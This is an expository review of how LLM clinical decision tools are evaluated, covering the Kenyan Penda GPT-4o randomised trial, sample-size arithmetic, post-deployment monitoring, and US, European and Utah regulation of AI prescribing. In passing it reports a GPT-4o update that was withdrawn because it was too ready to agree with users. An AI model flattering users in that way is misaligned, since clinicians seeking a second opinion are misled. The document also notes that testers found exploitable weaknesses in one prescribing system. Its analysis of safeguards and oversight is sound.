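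The outcomes that matter most, such as death, are rare in most clinics, so researchers often combine several events into one composite outcome. Others use a surrogate, an easier measure that they expect to go along with better health, such as the quality of a doctor's notes.

A superiority trial tests whether the tool is better than usual care. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is no worse than usual care by more than a margin fixed in advance, which suits a tool whose main benefit is saving time. Suppose the researchers will accept up to 0.5 percentage points more treatment failures. The tool passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to +0.4 points, but fails if it runs from −0.7 to +0.7 points, although the average difference is close to zero in both cases. A superiority trial that finds no significant difference has therefore not shown that the tool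 is as good as usual care, since small trials rarely find significant differences.

Clinicians know whether they are using the tool, but researchers can usually hide this from patients and from the people who judge the outcomes. Hiding it matters most when the outcome is a matter of opinion, such as whether a doctor missed a diagnosis. A trial also needs independent monitoring for harm while it is running, normally by a data and safety monitoring board that can recommend stopping it.

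### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Three guidelines set out what researchers should report about clinical studies of AI. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers a tool's first small-scale use in patient care, after a silent trial and before a large randomised one. Under this guideline, researchers should report who the users were and what training they had, how often they followed the advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether the team changed the system during the study. They should also report learning curves, because users may do better or worse as they get used to a tool. The four-week pilot of Shaked in an emergency department was a study at this stage.

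SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both published in 2020, extend the standard checklists for trials to cover AI. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the checklist for the protocol, the plan that researchers write before the trial, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the checklist for the final report. Both cover the version of the model, the skills its users need, how the team selected the input data and dealt with poor or missing data, how the output fed into decisions, and an analysis of the model's errors. If the protocol is public, readers can check whether the researchers changed their main outcome after seeing the results.

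The item about versions is especially important for LLMs, because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The guidelines cover only reporting, so a team can follow every item and still run a weak trial.

### The Kenyan trial

Penda's redesigned tool runs automatically as the clinician fills in the record. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested it in the same 16 clinics whose visits they had reviewed earlier. The study was one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The Gates Foundation funded the study.

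The tool sent the de-identified record to the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, then displayed suggestions and a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical ones. The statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to use the same record software with the tool switched off. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. It excluded people who came for routine visits such as vaccinations, people who needed emergency care and people the researchers could not contact afterwards.

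Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event, ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Two Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported event without knowing the patient's trial arm, and a third decided if they disagreed. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

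The analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed in 94 of 4,654 patients without the tool (2.0%) and 102 of 4,693 with it (2.2%). The table gives results adjusted for clinic and clinician. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely with the tool. For an event as rare as treatment failure, an odds ratio of 0.77 means the risk is about 23% lower.

| Outcome | Patients or visits assessed | Odds ratio, tool compared with no tool | 95% confidence interval |
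|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 9,347 | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 9,347 | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Better-rated diagnosis in the notes | 2,000 | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| More comprehensive notes | 2,000 | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Better-rated treatment plan | 2,000 | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| High patient satisfaction | 826 | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

The difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. This range suggests that the tool did not make treatment failure much more common. But Agweyu and colleagues had not set a non-inferiority margin in advance, and they warn against reading the result as proof of equal safety.

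### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures slightly favour the clinicians without the tool, while the adjusted odds ratio favours those with it. The paper does not explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the split of patients between the two arms differed by clinic. The statistician assigned clinicians in blocks of four, six or eight, which kept the number of clinicians in each arm almost equal but did not balance the arms within each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

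A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. The tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter in both.

| Invented clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Both together | 64 of 3,000 (2.1%) | 69 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

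The tool has a worse total only because most of its patients went to the clinic with sicker patients. Adjustment corrects this by comparing similar patients. The trial had only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, so a few clinicians with many patients and a high failure rate could similarly skew the raw totals.

The adjusted estimate deserves more weight because it accounts for both the clinics and the clinicians. It also fits the estimates from individual clinics, 14 of which favoured the tool, although each was very uncertain. When the team also adjusted for patients' age, sex, diagnosis and time of visit and for the clinician's experience, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). None of these results rules out the possibility that the tool had no effect.

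Two details add a little more doubt. The research assistants lost contact with 61 patients in the tool's arm and 29 in the other, which is a small share of all patients but not small compared with the 196 failures. The paper also describes its main analysis as intention-to-treat, which normally keeps all patients in their randomly assigned arms, yet the analysis excluded 254 visits in which staff had departed from the protocol. These visits were split almost evenly between the arms, so excluding them probably made little difference.

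### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

The tool's clearest benefit was to the notes. Physicians rated 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, and they gave those clinicians higher ratings for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and completeness. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from text that GPT-4o wrote. That would make the better notes weaker evidence of better care.

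The team's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. In the earlier record review, clinicians had to press a button to get the tool's advice and also left much of the helpful advice unused, a problem that showing the advice automatically did not solve.

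The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice, which a clinic needs to know before it buys such a tool. The trial cannot show what would happen if clinicians followed the good advice more often.

Most results for specific conditions, including antibiotic prescribing, malaria drugs, high blood pressure and malnutrition, did not differ between the arms. The exception was that clinicians with the tool identified fewer people as at risk of type 2 diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already recognised some of these people as having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance. If the tool had no effect on any of eight such outcomes, the probability of at least one "significant" difference would still be about one in three.

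The tool cost about $0.04 per patient to run, not including development or maintenance, and antibiotic spending was $0.15 per patient lower with it. The team did this cost analysis after seeing the main results. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both arms.

The clinics all belonged to one private urban network that already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so there may have been less to improve than in a rural or public clinic. Clinicians in the two arms worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, which would make the arms more alike. A software error also temporarily gave some clinicians in the comparison arm access to the tool, affecting 45 visits. Two weeks may be too short for some benefits to appear.

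Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary-care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so better reasoning may change their outcomes very little. Bilal Mateen, another researcher, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering".

### How many patients a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an event's rate from *p₁* to *p₂*, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many patients in each arm:

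n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. This requires 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 patients per arm and 4,600 in total. The design effect of 1.5 raises the total to about 6,900, and allowing for a 10% loss of patients raises it to 7,700. The target of 9,000 exceeded this by about 1,300.

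The table applies the same method to smaller benefits.

| Failure rate without and with the tool | Patients per arm, before adjustments | Total with design effect and 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.0% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| 2.0% and 1.5% | 10,800 | 36,000 |
| 2.0% and 1.8% | 73,100 | 244,000 |

The required number of patients rises steeply because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups. Detecting a benefit one-fifth as large takes more than 25 times as many patients.

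A fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would prevent one failure in every 500 patients, which would be worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents a visit. But at 90 patients per clinician, detecting that difference would take about 2,700 clinicians. Penda could not make up for this by running its trial for longer, because with a *ρ* of 0.006, 103 clinicians can never provide more information than about 18,000 unrelated patients, however many people they treat. Detecting the difference would take the equivalent of 146,000.

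The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what Agweyu and colleagues had planned for, although they attribute some of the trial's imprecision to a lower rate than expected. The bigger problem was the assumption that the tool might halve treatment failures, which is a lot to expect from advice that clinicians are free to ignore. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in outcomes as rare as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

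### Trials with other outcomes

Most other trials of LLMs in care have avoided this problem by choosing outcomes that need fewer patients. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of P&P Care, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that they had developed with residents and health workers. All 2,113 participants, from cities and villages in 11 Chinese provinces, consulted the chatbot, but a randomly chosen group first watched short videos on how to use it. The trial therefore measured the effect of the videos rather than that of the chatbot. A comparison with ordinary care was impractical because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

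The main outcome was participants' awareness of their health needs, which raters judged from the conversations without knowing who had watched the videos. The trial did not measure participants' health. Awareness scores averaged 2.95 among those who had watched the videos and 2.34 among those who had not, a difference of about half the typical spread of scores. The videos helped people aged 40 or older twice as much as younger people, and city residents more than rural ones. But participants who had watched the videos also wrote longer conversations, which gave the raters more text in which to find evidence of awareness.

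Li and colleagues also report that none of the chatbot's responses across 21,202 conversational turns was unsafe or contained a hallucination. Physicians did find hallucinations in the advice that the more capable GPT-4o gave at Penda, so the rate of zero may partly reflect how Li's team checked the responses.

*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports a non-inferiority study of discharge summaries from five London hospital sites. Practising physicians checked 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini against the full patient records. The outcome was whether the reviewer would sign off the summary with minor edits or none. GPT-4o mini's summaries passed the non-inferiority test, and their chance of approval was 22.2 percentage points higher than that of the clinicians' summaries. Reviewers gave 26.2% of GPT-4o mini's summaries a score of 3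 or more for potential harm from missing or wrong information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'.

These results suggest that discharge summaries by busy doctors are a low standard to beat. But the patients had left hospital in 2022 and 2023, before the LLM wrote its versions, so its summaries could not affect anyone's care, and the word "trial" in the headline is misleading. Nobody measured whether a family doctor who received the LLM's summary would make fewer mistakes. The median stay was only three days, and longer stays are harder to summarise.

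Stanford Health Care tested AI-drafted discharge summaries in live care during a ten-week pilot with 11 hospital physicians, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The system was based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians reported less burnout and saved a modest amount of time, but without a randomised comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this came from the software and how much from the novelty of taking part.

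Several trials have given LLM-written text to patients. Neurosurgeons at Dresden's university hospital planned two randomised trials in which patients would receive a plain-language version of their medical documents, checked by a doctor, before a consultation. The first was to enrol 300 outpatients. The neurosurgeons planned to measure the quality of communication, the patient's understanding, how difficult the doctor found the conversation, and how long it lasted. A trial with 150 patients per arm can detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in scores, which explains why trials often use such outcomes.

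The results appeared in the autumn of 2026. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) found that patients who received the summaries reported better interactions with their doctors. *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (Redacción Médica, 2026) describes what is probably the same German trial. It reports modest improvements in satisfaction and consultation time, but notes that the researchers did not study the effect on health.

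At a university hospital in Munich, 200 cancer patients received either the original report of their CT scan or a version that an LLM had simplified. The average reading time fell from seven minutes to two, according to the German science news service idw. However, the simplified reports contained clinically relevant errors, according to The ASCO Post, and a patient who has only the simplified version cannot notice them. The trial was not blinded, and it was quasi-randomised, which means the researchers assigned patients by a method that was not truly random.

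A trial in Croatia was easier to blind because readers could not tell who had written the text. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical evidence with the official plain-language ones from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. The main outcome was how strongly the 133 patients intended to follow the advice, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two kinds of summary did not differ significantly overall. Further tests suggested they were equivalent on this outcome and on comprehension, but the researchers added those tests afterwards. Patients who intend to exercise during cancer treatment may also not do so.

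The ASCO Post also describes a randomised trial of an LLM that answered patients' questions before prostate cancer surgery. The trial measured patients' anxiety, which matters in its own right, and clinicians' workload. It did not measure whether the surgery went better.

### How few studies reach patients

Trials of any kind are a small part of the research. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 187 studies that tested LLMs on eye care. Half used general questions or invented patients, and only 45 clearly used data from real patients. Four studies, or 2.1%, tested an LLM in a working clinic, and none was a randomised trial. The search ended in November 2024, before the Kenyan trial began, so the share has probably risen since.

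The same pattern appears in research on communication with patients. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews 14 studies on this subject, 11 of which only rated the chatbot's text. Evaluations in emergency medicine have been stronger. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 evaluations of AI decision support in emergency departments, of which eight used live or prospective testing and seven relied only on past records. But that review covers all kinds of AI, including many older and narrower models that hospitals have had longer to test.

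### Whether every use needs a trial

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence a hospital should demand. Zhang and colleagues, the ophthalmology reviewers, take the strict position that an LLM should enter routine eye care only after a successful randomised trial. Before that trial, they propose testing it on benchmarks, then on past records, then in a silent trial and a supervised pilot.

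The best argument for measuring patient outcomes is that surrogate outcomes can mislead. Doctors had assumed that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would reduce deaths. In a randomised trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

LLM research has milder examples. The review of chatbots found that replies rated more empathetic were sometimes less consistent with scientific consensus and more likely to cause harm. In an earlier comparison of about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, Korom and colleagues (2025) found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with a tool almost identical to the one in the randomised trial. The trial found much better notes but no significant fall in treatment failures. A hospital with only the earlier results might have expected a clear benefit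 to patients.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial attributed no serious adverse events to the tool, but with 4,693 patients in the tool's arm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600, or over 600 cases in a million visits. This is also a reason to keep monitoring a tool after adoption. Still, a comparison arm makes serious adverse events much easier to interpret. Fourteen patients in the tool's arm died or went into hospital, which would have looked alarming without the 17 in the other arm.

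One argument against requiring a trial for every use is that trials are expensive and slow. The Kenyan team phoned thousands of patients twice and had physicians judge the outcomes. The paper came out 11 months after the last patient enrolled, by which time newer models had overtaken GPT-4o. If regulators insisted on proof of better health, they would in effect ban tools with small benefits, since few organisations could recruit 244,000 patients. Waiting is also harmful where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

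Many uses also seem too minor to justify a trial, such as finding a date in a chart or drafting a letter that a doctor will correct. The disagreement is largely about whether the doctor's check is reliable. If doctors catch nearly all errors, a drafting tool carries little risk and a hospital can judge it by the time it saves, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors often miss errors.

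Matching the trial to the claim is more reasonable than requiring the same trial for everything. A vendor that promises to save doctors time should have to show it in a randomised comparison of working time, which can be small because every doctor contributes many hours of data. A vendor that promises fewer deaths or complications should have to run a trial that counts them. Tools that act without a clinician's check, or that replace an existing test, need the strongest evidence, because no later step would catch their mistakes.

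Randomisation also costs little once a tool is part of the record software. Penda only had to switch the tool on for some clinicians and off for others. Most of the cost was in the follow-up, and a health system that already records deaths, admissions and return visits could use those records instead of phone calls. The records would not include patients who went elsewhere for care, but the trial could include far more people. Hospitals often introduce new software one ward at a time. If they randomise the order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial, they can compare wards that have the tool with wards still waiting for it.

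## Model updates, monitoring and regulation

A randomised trial tests one version of a model in one group of clinics for a few months. Its results become a poorer guide to current performance when the vendor replaces the model, someone rewrites the prompt, or patients and medical practice change.

The model in the Kenyan trial was already outdated when the paper appeared in June 2026, as OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025 and several successors since. Agweyu and colleagues say the tool ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began on 22 April, so it is unclear which version clinicians used at first. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better.

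Some published evidence comes from even older models. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, published in January 2026, tested a summarising tool at UC San Diego Health that ran the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The tool could handle 8,192 tokens, including its own output, which is about a quarter of the length of the average record in the Shanghai pregnancy study.

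A model can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too ready to agree with users. This is a serious fault in a model used for second opinions. Companies usually offer dated versions that do not change, but they eventually retire them. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely.

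A prompt written for one model may work differently with its replacement. Penda's prompt set the rules for green, yellow and red alerts and included worked examples. If a new model applied the same rules more strictly, it might issue twice as many red alerts, and clinicians who already ignored much of the advice might ignore more of it.

A change in the patient population can make a model unreliable even if its software stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan switched off the first Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Many patients had fevers caused by the virus, so the link the model made between fever and bacterial sepsis no longer held.

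### Testing a successor

Findings about clinicians and clinics should carry over to a new model better than findings about the old model's advice. Penda's clinicians often ignored the tool's advice, and they would probably ignore much of a better model's advice too. But reviewers rated 4.2% of red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate, and that figure applies only to GPT-4o with Penda's prompt.

The cheapest way for a hospital to check an updated model is to run the old and new versions on a fixed test set of its own past cases, kept private so that no developer can train on them. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 920. The new model may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 30. Physicians should read those 30 cases, because one new prescribing error could matter more than several corrected errors in writing out a diagnosis.

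A non-inferiority check can establish that a new model is not much worse than the old one. Suppose Penda wanted to show that unsafe alerts had not risen by more than 2 percentage points from 4.2%. For an 80% chance of showing this when the two models are equally safe, reviewers would need about this many alerts from each:

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.042 × 0.958 / 0.02² ≈ 1,600

This check takes a panel of physicians a few weeks, whereas a trial large enough to detect a small change in treatment failures would need hundreds of thousands of patients. The check measures the safety of the advice, not patients' health, so it is most useful when an earlier trial has already tested the same tool with an older model.

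The hospital can then run the new model silently alongside the old one on live patients. If nothing goes wrong, it can switch a randomly chosen group of clinicians to the new model before switching the rest. This staged switch takes few resources and measures whether clinicians respond differently to the new model's advice.

### What to log and when to stop

To monitor a model, the hospital should start by logging the model version, the prompt version, the data and documents the model received, the output and the time for every answer. It should also record whether the clinician accepted, edited or ignored the advice, and later add the patient's outcome. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether a change in the answers came from the software or the patients.

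The inputs usually give the earliest warning, because outcomes can take days to appear for sepsis and years for cancer. A common measure of change is the population stability index. Staff divide patients into categories and compare each category's share at validation, *p*, with its share now, *q*:

PSI = sum over all categories of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The population stability index measures how much the distribution of an input has shifted. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 45%, the index, calculated over two age groups, is about 0.10. Many analysts treat values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift and higher values as a serious one. These cut-offs are conventions, and a large shift in an input that hardly affects the model's output may do no harm.

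Staff should also monitor the model's outputs. If a tool normally shows a red alert in 10% of 1,000 visits a week, the weekly share will almost always fall within three standard deviations of that rate, between 7.2% and 12.8%, when only chance is involved. Staff should investigate any result outside that range.

Outcomes are the most important signal, but they can mislead once clinicians act on the model's advice. If a nurse responds to a correct warning and prevents the illness, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record. Retraining the model on such records could teach it to stop warning about the kind of patients its warnings had helped. Reviewers therefore need to read a sample of cases as well as count outcomes.

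Before launch, the hospital should decide which signals will make it suspend the tool and who has the authority to suspend it. The table gives examples.

| Signal | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of red alerts leaves its usual range | New model, new prompt or different patients | Check the version log and review a sample of alerts |
| A laboratory result stops reaching the model | A software update elsewhere in the hospital | Switch the tool off until staff repair the connection |
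| Clinicians reject much more of the advice | Worse advice, or too many alerts | Have physicians read the rejected advice |
| Predicted risks no longer match outcomes | The condition has become more or less common | Recalibrate, then test again |
| Advice probably contributed to serious harm | Any of the above | Suspend the tool and investigate |

### Why voluntary feedback is not enough

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an assistant into its Epic record software. The assistant runs an open model, Qwen3-235B, on the hospital's own server and answers clinicians' questions from the patient's notes and medical literature. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, then a hospital-wide release. From May to October 2025, 1,028 people used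 the assistant in 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information, summarise records or write notes.

Users could rate any answer, and the project team reviewed the ratings. Pilot physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the release, users gave 190 ratings, fewer than one for every 100 answers. Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot physicians rated more often because they were unusually keen volunteers and knew they were being watched.

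Even the ratings users did give were hard to interpret. One physician in the pilot rated an answer positively but complained that it left out the details of an operation. Users reported only one hallucination in the pilot, a statement that doctors had considered palliative care, which was true but absent from the notes. Omissions were the most common specific complaint, and several came from missing data, such as pathology reports the software had not indexed. The real number of omissions was probably higher, because doctors who don't know a report exists can't complain that the summary left it out.

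Griot and colleagues propose random sampling and automated checks by a second model. Sampling takes reviewers little time. If they read 300 randomly chosen answers and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%. At the Belgian hospital, that would have meant reading about 13 answers a week for five months.

A second model can check every answer, but staff still need to review the answers it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error, and the checker catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the good answers. It flags 65 answers, 16 of which contain a serious error. Staff read 65 answers instead of 1,000 and miss four errors. To measure the checker's real error rates, they also need to read some answers it did not flag.

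The hospital tests each new model on MedQA and on internal tasks, then has selected physicians use it in real work for a fixed period before everyone gets it. The internal tasks and the physicians' trial are probably more useful than MedQA, which does not test whether a model can summarise a Belgian patient's notes.

### The rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a law from 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

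- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool that answers clinicians' questions and cites its sources can meet all four conditions. EAGLE, the model that predicts lung cancer mutations from slides, fails the first, and a chatbot that advises patients on treatment fails the third. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy on software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The fourth condition is the weakest protection, because the experiments on automation bias found that doctors who can check advice often do not.

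A company normally needs new FDA clearance for a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, it has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan suits an image model whose maker intends to retrain it for new scanners. It is harder to write one for replacing the LLM in a general assistant, because nobody can list everything users will ask.

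### The rules in Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The maker then needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. Software goes into class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

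Hospitals can avoid certification for devices they make and use themselves. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant under this exemption, Article 5(5), and judged that it corresponded to class IIa. The hospital still has to meet the regulation's safety and performance requirements, and it cannot supply the device to another institution.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a second set of rules. It treats AI in devices that a notified body must assess as high-risk. Makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Griot and colleagues prepared their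 assistant for the high-risk rules anyway.

Great Britain still uses medical device regulations from 2002, which put much medical software in class I, where makers declare their own compliance. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move many of these products into higher classes. It also accepts devices with European certification. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, software that listens to consultations and summarises them with generative AI needs at least class I registration. The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI, and its AI Airlock programme lets companies test products under supervision.

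Some countries' regulators do not cover such tools. Kenya's regulator decided that Penda's tool fell outside its remit, although an ethics committee and the national research commission had approved the trial.

### Products that regulators have authorised

Regulators have authorised products built on foundation models, but for narrower uses than the models could be applied to. In 2025, the FDA cleared software from the Israeli company Aidoc that uses Aidoc's own foundation model to find rib fractures on CT scans. In January 2026, it cleared a version for a range of urgent abdominal findings. The software moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan. Companies usually support such applications with the software's sensitivity and specificity on past scans, rather than evidence that it improves patient outcomes.

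In Europe, the LLM product Prof. Valmed has a class IIb certificate, although doctors in the ALLIANCE trial did no better with it than with their usual resources.

The FDA does not seem to have authorised an LLM for open-ended advice on diagnosis or treatment. Its public list of AI devices has not traditionally identified those built on foundation models, which makes them hard to count. Most LLM tools that American clinicians use rely on the exemption for decision support and have never needed FDA clearance.

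### Prescriptions without a clinician in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI act by itself. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company for up to a year at a time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

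The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent blood tests, and applies clinical guidelines. It passes the request to a physician if the case is complicated, the information conflicts, or the patient or pharmacist asks for one. The software logs each decision, and a second LLM reviews every conversation.

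A newer pilot goes further and has let an app from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne since September 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The app chooses from approved skin treatments using facial photographs and the patient's answers. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe oral drugs. Both pilots reduce physicians' involvement in stages.

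| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
| The AI issues prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Physicians review only a sample | 5–10% each month | Weekly |

Utah later tightened the Doctronic plan. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before it can renew that group without prior approval, and the office must agree to the change. Counting by group matters because the original list of 192 drugs ranged from vitamins to blood thinners. The office also removed two drugs, including flecainide, one of the two heart drugs that increased deaths in the 1991 trial. Even if 250 renewals produced no harmful errors, the true rate of such errors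 could still be up to about 1.2%, which is high for a blood thinner.

The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that a physician was still authorising every request after three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most outcome measurements to later stages.

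In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For every 1,000 requests, the AI alone would therefore have issued about 65 renewals that a physician would not have approved as recommended. The disagreements may have been minor, and Doctronic classified none above "minor-to-moderate risk". But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation before they decide may also agree with it too readily.

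*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late. The state has since given a board working group a role in reviewing proposals.

Another dispute is whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, a question the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered in May. Without the record, the AI depends on the prescription database and the patient's answers. A patient with failing kidneys may wrongly say that a recent blood test was fine, whereas a doctor who had the result would stop metformin. However, many doctors also renew prescriptions without looking closely at the record, and a patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug that works.

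Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe. Nolla's app analyses photographs and serves patients directly, so it seems to fail two of the four conditions for exempt software. In July 2026, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal programme.

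Utah's agreements leave responsibility with people. Each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, the company must have insurance or funds to cover malpractice claims, and patients keep the right to sue. The Doctronic agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision from the office. By then Utah had also approved August AI, another prescription renewal service, and Expect Fitness, which designs pelvic floor exercise plans. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review.
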